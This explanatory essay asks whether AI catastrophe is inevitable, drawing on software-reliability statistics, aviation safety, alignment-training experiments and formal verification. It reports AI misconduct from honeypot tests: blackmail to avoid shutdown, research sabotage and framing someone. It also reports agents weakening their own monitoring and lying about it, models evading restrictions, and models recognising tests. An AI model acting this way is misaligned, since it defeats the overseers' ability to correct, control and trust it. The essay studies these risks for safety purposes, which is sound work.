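ICAO's Council President credits decades of identifying risks, learning from accidents and strengthening oversight for making flying safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives more of the credit to new generations of aircraft and steady small improvements. ICAO and Airbus each have an interest in the explanation they give, but the two are compatible. After a crash, investigators examine the wreckage and flight recordings and publish what they find, and regulators can then order a change to every aircraft of that type. AVweb reported that IATA worries about slow investigations because a late report delays the repair.

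Learning from air crashes depends on three conditions. First, even the worst crash leaves the rest of the fleet, the investigators and the regulators unharmed. Second, designs change slowly, so lessons from one aircraft apply to the next. Third, cracks in a wing do not start growing in new ways to evade inspection once engineers can detect them. AI developers meet the first condition as long as failures stay small. They meet the second less well because they release new models every few months, and they may not meet the third at all if a model has bad motives.

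Aviation has also made fatal accidents rare without ending them. If about four a year is now typical, the world's airliners would go only about one year in fifty without one. That rate is tolerable because a single crash can do only limited harm.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can build a very reliable system from less reliable parts by using several and taking a vote. In software, this means having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. It gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

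Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted into the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference version.

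Six of the programs made no mistakes in a million tests, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But 1,255 of the tests caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual error rates would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

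In their published counts, a single program failed on average about 700 times in the million tests, while a pair of programs failed together about 13 times. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about one joint failure for every three pairs. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures roughly fiftyfold, which is a large benefit but far less than the nearly two thousandfold reduction expected from multiplying the individual failure rates.

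Some of the shared mistakes came from shared misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The group's most experienced real-time programmer made several errors that others also made.

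Programs can fail together even without any such misunderstanding. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that every program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two of them fail together once in 10,000, because both fail only on hard inputs. Multiplying their overall rates would give once in a million.

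Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one application and that N-version programming might still be worth using. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment so sharply that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Other researchers have since found the same pattern. The method is attracting interest again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. But if copies of one model write all the versions, there is less reason to expect the versions to fail independently than there was when 27 students wrote them.

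### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing. If its chance of failure on each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

When a system completes *n* trials without a failure, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

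Failure-free testing is of little use for showing that a failure rate is very low. To support aviation's target of one catastrophic fault in a billion flight hours with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without one. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

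Redundancy does not solve this problem, because engineers still have to show that the redundant versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think their system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Tests like Knight and Leveson's can reveal that versions are not independent when the overlap in their failures is large, but tests cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter most.

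Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military command system that was repaired after every failure in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, or roughly with the square root of testing time. If the hazard rate never fell faster than that, its sum over time would be infinite and another failure would be certain. These figures cover only one program, and if it had a limited number of faults and every repair worked, the failures would eventually stop. But repairs can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the system worse as better. This finding supports the eventual-failure argument more than any other from ordinary software,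 because the failure rate in those systems stops falling.

Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is should, after 1,000 hours without a failure, give it a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. Better odds require other grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or small changes to an older system that has worked well for years. These grounds justify only limited confidence. Telephone switches in the Bell network reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

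Computing has become far cheaper since then. In a newsletter retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate vastly more tests, but thought this made the test set-up the weak point. More tests do not help if the simulator or the program that checks the results is wrong. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

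None of this is evidence that failure rates are high. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers might achieve an extremely low rate and not know it for many years. They advised avoiding the need for such a rate. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needed separate safeguards.

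An AI company can collect trials much faster than an aircraft maker. If a model answers a billion queries without causing harm, the upper bound on its failure rate is three harmful answers per billion, assuming that somebody would have noticed any harm. But the model may answer another billion queries the next day, and the bound allows for three harmful answers among those. The same is true after any number of clean trials, because the bound always allows for three failures in an equal number of further trials.

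### Forecasting failures too rare to see

AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and found malicious intent in only eight. The AI itself could be described as the malicious party in only two of those. One involved a video-game opponent that exploited a bug, and the other involved bots that kept undoing one another's edits on Wikipedia. The list provides some information about causes but, like other catalogues of accidents, doesn't provide a failure rate.

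Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests that produce no harmful answers. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it by asking the same question many times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

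They then take the ten test questions with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst question in a hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of questions by ten has halved the exponent. If that continues, the chance rises to 1 in 100 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1 in 10 for the worst in 100,000. The developer has good reason to expect some harmful answers after release, even though it has seen none so far.

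To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and checked them against samples of up to 90,000. Their forecast of the worst question's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were that close. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

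This method improves on counting failures because it lets developers measure a quantity that rises before a failure occurs. Engineers can watch a beam bend before it breaks, but Littlewood and Strigini had complained that software gives no such warning. The forecast still depends on the trend continuing and on the questions after release resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach when one fails. The method would also give little warning of a model that behaves perfectly until it meets one particular signal, since its elicitation probabilities could stay near zero in every test that lacked the signal.

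### Right once and right every time

Mistakes in ordinary tasks are much easier to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families, each with one question and three close variants, and every model tried each question six times.

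The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

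If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception. This clustering is encouraging for developers, because they can find and work on a weakness that keeps turning up in the same place.

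The exam is harder than ordinary work because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are not failure rates for everyday use. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8 percent of the original questions right on one attempt. Errors such as miscounting mugs are harmless, so the results are not direct evidence about catastrophe. But they are evidence against any safety plan that relies on a model doing a simple thing correctly every time, such as checking an action against a list of forbidden ones.

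### A flaw that two years of review missed

All of these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past, but that can suddenly stop being true when a better searcher looks for flaws. HAWK was an experimental method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. Its international design team included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate to become a United States government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

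In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that HAWK's security depends on a repeating mathematical grid called a lattice. Researchers had already proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found. One AI agent considered the idea and rejected it, but a second worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the agents was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

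HAWK's two-year record without a break reflected what reviewers were able to find, although it had looked like evidence of HAWK's strength. The flaw had been there from the beginning, and the chance of finding it rose sharply once a more capable searcher started looking. This supports the adversarial version of the eventual-failure argument, because a safeguard's clean record against people may be weak evidence that it will hold against an AI that is better at finding weaknesses.

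The rest of the story supports the other side. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026, before anyone had used it to protect anything. The review process exists to find flaws before a standard comes into use, and it did so here with a new kind of reviewer, an AI model. Not every design fails under this kind of review. The same model also worked on AES, which the United States adopted in 2001 and which is one of the most studied ciphers. It improved the best known attack on a version weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, but even that attack is far too slow to use, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

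HAWK did no harm because the people with the strongest available searcher wanted to report what it found. People guarding against an AI may not have that advantage.

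## Whether the ability to do harm leads to harm

The AI that found HAWK's flaw could have done the same search for a thief. The outcome depended on what the people running it wanted. The eventual-failure argument starts from what a system can do, and Yudkowsky thought people often infer from this what it will do without considering its aims.

### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

An AI's ability to do something doesn't imply that it will. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to the mistake of assuming that it will. In his example, someone observes that smarter beings can make larger cheesecakes, reasons that a superintelligent AI could make them as big as cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the AI would also want to make them.

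Yudkowsky found the same gap in more serious arguments. One is that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Another is that it could invent medicines that save millions of lives, so people should build it. Both leave out the step in which the AI decides to do these things. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on a reprint of Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, took the charge of fallacy to apply to anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. That is too broad, because Yudkowsky objected to these arguments only when they gave no support for the missing step, such as reasons to expect bad motives.

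Yudkowsky raised the same objection to the claim that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He argued that, as in his earlier example of Gandhi, being able to change a motive is no reason to change it. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder.

Yudkowsky also warned that separating capability from motive is "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". A neural network does not store its abilities and aims separately. "Motive" is shorthand for what a system reliably steers towards, which people mostly have to infer from its behaviour.

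### Possibility and probability

In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan replied to four claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. He accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, and that an AI need not hate people to hurt them, since one built only to make paperclips could use their atoms for more paperclips. But he objected to the claim of a "possibility" of AIs gaining capability very rapidly. Taken literally, he wrote, that possibility exists in every scenario, and he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

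Yudkowsky conceded the point about the word "possibility" in the first comment, writing that it means nothing and "only probabilities matter". He declined to name a year for AI as capable as people, though he said his own plans seemed to assume somewhere between 8 and 40 years. The concession matters because he gave no weight to mere possibility even though he was already very worried about AI. The first line of the eventual-failure argument establishes only that harm is possible, so supporting the second line requires a probability.

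Caplan also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group of people is automatically nice either. He suggested a better premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice", and found it plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose. One commenter replied that Caplan had already accepted the paperclip example, which seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident. The objection is fair, although how easily this could happen depends on how often training produces an AI with such a single-minded goal.

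Estimating the probability of each claim does not settle much if the estimates are guesses. Another commenter gave each of the four claims a 50 percent chance, multiplied them to get about 6 percent, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. This calculation assumes the claims are independent, which they are not. Even a 6 percent risk can be worth worrying about, since few people would board an airliner with that chance of crashing.

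### Four routes from ability to harm

An AI that can do harm may do it through a random fault, an honest mistake, a bad motive or misuse by a person. A good motive and greater capability each help more with some of these causes than with others.

| Route | Example with the payments assistant | Does a good motive block it? | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A memory error changes an account number | No, but the AI has a reason to add checks | Rarer if the AI uses its ability to add checks |
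| Honest mistake | It pays a convincing fake invoice | No, but the AI has a reason to look for its errors | Rarer on any given task |
| Bad motive | It moves money to an account it controls | Yes, by definition | Likelier to succeed |
| Misuse | An employee has it pay a firm he secretly owns | Only if the AI sees what is going on and nobody can change its motive | Harder to trick, but more useful to someone who controls it |

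The table gives the chance of harm on one task, and a more capable AI usually gets more tasks. If the assistant becomes ten times less likely to pay a fake invoice but handles a hundred times as many invoices, it will pay ten times as many fakes. The invoices may also be larger. A commenter on Caplan's post had repaired bugs that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, and every repair began with some kind of restart and a restored backup. He worried about software with power over the whole world because the world has no reset switch or backups.

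People who misuse an AI can also give it bad motives. A well-motivated assistant may refuse to pay the employee's firm, but someone who steals a copy may be able to retrain it until it agrees. The governments Caplan had in mind would build a hostile AI from the start.

Builders who mean well can also produce an AI with a bad motive, and Yudkowsky distinguished two ways this can happen. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. For instance, they might train an AI to help customers and get one that flatters customers to earn high ratings. In a philosophical failure, the AI works as intended, but the builders chose the wrong aim, so achieving it helps nobody. More testing may reveal the flattery, but it will not show builders that their aim is bad if they already think it is good.

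Real incidents often combine several routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses security tests in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet and they got into real computer systems. It also covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers deliberately gave the model internet access and it took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the configuration error, which was a human mistake, would not have prevented the institute's incident.

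It can be hard to tell why an AI did something it should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, all with minimal real-world effects. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data. A person might do these things because they misunderstood the rules or because they cared more about finishing the job, and the actions would look the same.

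### Why searching is different from bad luck

Unlike a random fault, an AI with a bad motive looks for ways to act on it, so it is a mistake to estimate how often it will do harm from the fraction of its possible actions that are harmful. Yudkowsky calls anything that pursues a target, whether or not it has a mind, an optimization process, "a system which hits small targets in large search spaces". For example, almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a working car. Someone assembling molecules at random would need many ages of the universe to produce one, yet factories make cars every day.

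A combination lock shows how much difference feedback can make. A lock with ten wheels of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, so a person spinning the wheels at random needs ten billion tries on average. A thief who can feel a click when a wheel reaches the right digit can solve one wheel at a time, and needs at most a hundred tries. An AI that can see whether an attempt has brought it closer to its goal has the same advantage.

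Repairs also help less against an AI that searches for openings than against random faults. Suppose a system has ten dangerous openings, and a random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each one in a year. The chance of at least one hit is about 1 percent, and closing five openings halves it. If a hostile AI instead has an even chance of finding each opening in a year, its chance of finding at least one is 99.9 percent, and closing five reduces this only to 97 percent. Yudkowsky compared an optimization process to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. If one road were closed, the friend would take another route to the airport.

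An AI's record of doing no harm is weaker evidence that it isn't hostile than that it is unlikely to cause harm by accident, because a hostile AI could behave well until it saw a good opportunity.

Colbourn's claim that doom gets in through the tiniest crack is therefore reasonable only if the AI is looking for cracks. Even a determined AI will succeed only if there is a crack it can reach.

### Searching for its own errors

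An AI trying to avoid harm can look for its own faults with the same abilities that would let it do harm. After discussing the murder pill, Yudkowsky considered an AI that means well but makes a mistake when changing itself. He suggested that a true AI might be inventive enough to design large changes and able to check its steps with extreme reliability. It might then keep the same goals through a great many changes.

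There is some evidence that AI can search for faults to fix as well as openings to exploit. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including privacy violations. Taking one kind at a time, it searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the models' scores on the chosen benchmarks without making them less capable. But people had picked the targets and Claude was repairing other models, so the result is evidence about its ability, not its motives. Benchmarks also cover only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to measure.

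A careful AI seems to have a harder job than a hostile one, because it has to avoid every serious error, while the hostile AI needs only one opportunity. But the careful AI does not need to know exactly which actions are harmful if it is willing to ask someone or do nothing when it is unsure. This does not help if the AI is mistaken about what counts as harm, because it will check a harmful action against its mistaken idea and find nothing wrong.

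As capability grows, more of the total risk comes to depend on motive. Let *b* be the chance that an AI has a bad motive, *s* the chance that it then succeeds in doing serious harm, and *m* the chance that a well-motivated AI does serious harm by mistake. Leaving aside random faults and misuse, the overall chance is

*bs* + (1 − *b*)*m*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 5 percent for both a weak AI and a strong one. The weak AI makes more serious mistakes (*m* is 2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the strong AI) but would seldom succeed at deliberate harm (*s* is 1 percent, compared with 60 percent). The weak AI's overall risk is about 2 percent, nearly all of it from mistakes, while the strong AI's is about 3.1 percent, nearly all of it from bad motives. Reducing *b* to 0.5 percent would lower the strong AI's risk to about 0.4 percent, while eliminating all its mistakes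 would lower it only to about 3 percent.

### Teaching a model why

Developers try to reduce *b* through training, but people use a model in situations it wasn't trained on, so the good behaviour has to carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using a fault that Anthropic had described the year before. When researchers put AI models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas, the models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

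Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, known as honeypots because each tempts the model with an unethical way to reach its goal. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests had it act on its own using software tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which fits this explanation.

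They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 percent |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
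| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1 percent |

The last row is the most striking because the model never faced a temptation itself in that training. It only advised users who could get something they wanted by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. This worked as well as 28 times more training on near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character and priorities Anthropic wants it to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was much higher, at 19 percent.

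In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Other work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* similarly suggests that models benefit more from later alignment training if they first learn the content of such a document.

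These results are evidence that a disposition learned in conversation can affect what a model does when it acts alone. However, training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test scores without improving results on the broader audit. A developer who relied on that training would have removed the visible sign of the problem but left most of it in place.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had recognised that they were tests, which is another reason to doubt its low scores.

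Kutasov and colleagues tried their methods mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypots, but the researchers could not rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

### Lindsey's judgement

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a judgement in a statement of research plans, not an experimental result. The team behind it studies the inner workings of models, so it has some interest in emphasising what ordinary training misses.

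Still, it is consistent with the May results, in which the most obvious kind of training had little effect outside the tests. Lindsey could also cite later incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Whatever good dispositions their training had produced did not prevent this behavior.

Lindsey added that models' motives may be getting harder to determine. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves investigators with less evidence of why a model did something, which is one reason his team now examines models' internal activity for signs of misbehaviour.

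### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not done so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that both agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

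OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The incidents could be honest mistakes, since people misread instructions too. The false denial is harder to explain as an honest mistake, although AI models also make false statements about their own work with no apparent purpose.

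An over-persistent agent should weaken monitoring mainly when the monitoring gets in the way of a task, and about as often as it removes any other obstacle. An agent that is trying to avoid oversight should single out monitoring, especially when it has something to hide. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Until those tests produce results, two incidents are too few to choose between the two explanations.

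Even the milder explanation is a problem for the "will not" position. Yudkowsky's design depended on an AI that would ask its programmers before doing something it might have misjudged, but the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and did not ask.

### How far motive lowers the hazard rate

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he remained very worried about the future. These views are consistent because the same chance of a bad motive is more dangerous in a more capable AI.

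The drop from 22 percent to about 1 percent is large, but those figures show only how often one older model gave in to three kinds of fictional temptation. Nobody knows how closely the chance of serious harm in real use follows them. Even if that chance fell by the same factor and then stayed level, failure would only come later. To prevent it, developers would have to keep lowering the chance fast enough from one generation of AI to the next.

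They would also need a way to tell that they were doing so, and a series of test scores is a poor one. A test stops being informative once models have trained on similar scenarios or learned to recognise it. Researchers then have to write a new test, and a lower failure rate on the new test may mean only that it is easier.

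## Whether a proof can reduce the chance of harm to zero

A test covers only the situations that testers try, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of. If people could prove that an AI will never do serious harm, its hazard rate would be zero in every period and the second line of the eventual-failure argument would be false. Some researchers want developers to produce such proofs, while others argue that they are mathematically impossible.

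### Guaranteed safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI that is smarter than people. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood or do the impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people can accept a proof from an AI they do not trust.

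Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules. Computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA would run only programs that came with a valid proof. A terrorist might still get an AI to design a virus, but the DNA machine would not make it. People would write the rules with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expected most of these programs not to be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify easily.

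Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader research programme. Their group included Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, whose Scientist AI is one way to produce the first of the three parts that a guarantee needs:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
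- The verifier is the method that shows that the AI meets the specification, if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

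### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a controller fills a 100-litre tank. Once a minute it reads a gauge, and it runs the pump for the next minute only if the reading is 90 litres or less. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. In the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, no other water gets in, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 2 litres.

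If the tank holds at most 97 litres at the start of a minute, there are two cases:

- The gauge reads 90 or less. The tank then holds at most 92 litres, and the pump can raise this to 97 at most.
- The gauge reads more than 90. The pump stays off, so the level cannot rise.

Either way, the tank holds at most 97 litres when the next minute starts, so the same reasoning applies to that minute. A tank that starts at or below 97 litres will therefore never overflow, even if the controller runs forever. The pump can flood the room, but within the world model the hazard rate is exactly zero.

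A real tank could still overflow if the gauge stuck at 80. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000 for each minute, the guaranteed probability is 87 percent after a day and only 36 percent after a week. This is the survival product again, but the risk now comes from the assumptions instead of the controller. The true probability of meeting the specification may be much higher than this minimum, because a wrong assumption does not always cause a flood.

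Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. Operators could also approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before renewing the approval.

### Advice that does no harm

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to explain why specifications are difficult to write. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the person and the world, so a precise definition would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

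The developer could prove something simpler, for example that the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label. But the chatbot could still recommend the maximum dose of two medicines that are dangerous together. A proxy for safety like this may work well in ordinary use but fail once a capable AI is optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A stronger AI therefore needs a more accurate specification.

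### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no checker can correctly tell for every program whether it has that behaviour. Never harming anyone is one such behaviour, provided that someone can define harm precisely.

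*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a program that runs a second program in isolation, then harms people if the second program stops. A perfect test for harm would have to determine whether the second program stops, which no test can do in every case. The paper assumes that a superintelligent AI could run any program, and concludes that no algorithm could reliably contain it.

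Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argued that a proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, which needs its own verifier, and so on without end. More checking can make an error less likely but can never make us certain there is none. This is true, but it does not show that the remaining doubt is large. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so many people can examine the checker itself.

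### Programs that people build to be checked

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers do not need to predict arbitrary programs. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but anyone can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can likewise prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed for the purpose, and they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that complex programs may still have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice.

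A checker can also approve only programs that come with a valid proof and reject all the rest, including some that are safe. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker does not have to recognise every safe program. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would work this way.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that people already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but thought that an AI able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. Their theorem does not support this claim, which is about which programs are useful. They also accepted that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

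*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) proposed building AIs that always stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always produces an answer. If its inputs have a fixed length, a tester could in principle try every one. But even 100-bit inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

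Melo and colleagues therefore suggested adding a "judge" program that examines each answer before anyone receives it and replaces any unacceptable answer with a harmless one. A perfect judge would stop every harmful answer, whatever network produced it. They warned that this guarantee can fail when a developer puts the network in a loop to make an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge examines only single answers. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, but the judge must also be able to assess a whole course of action.

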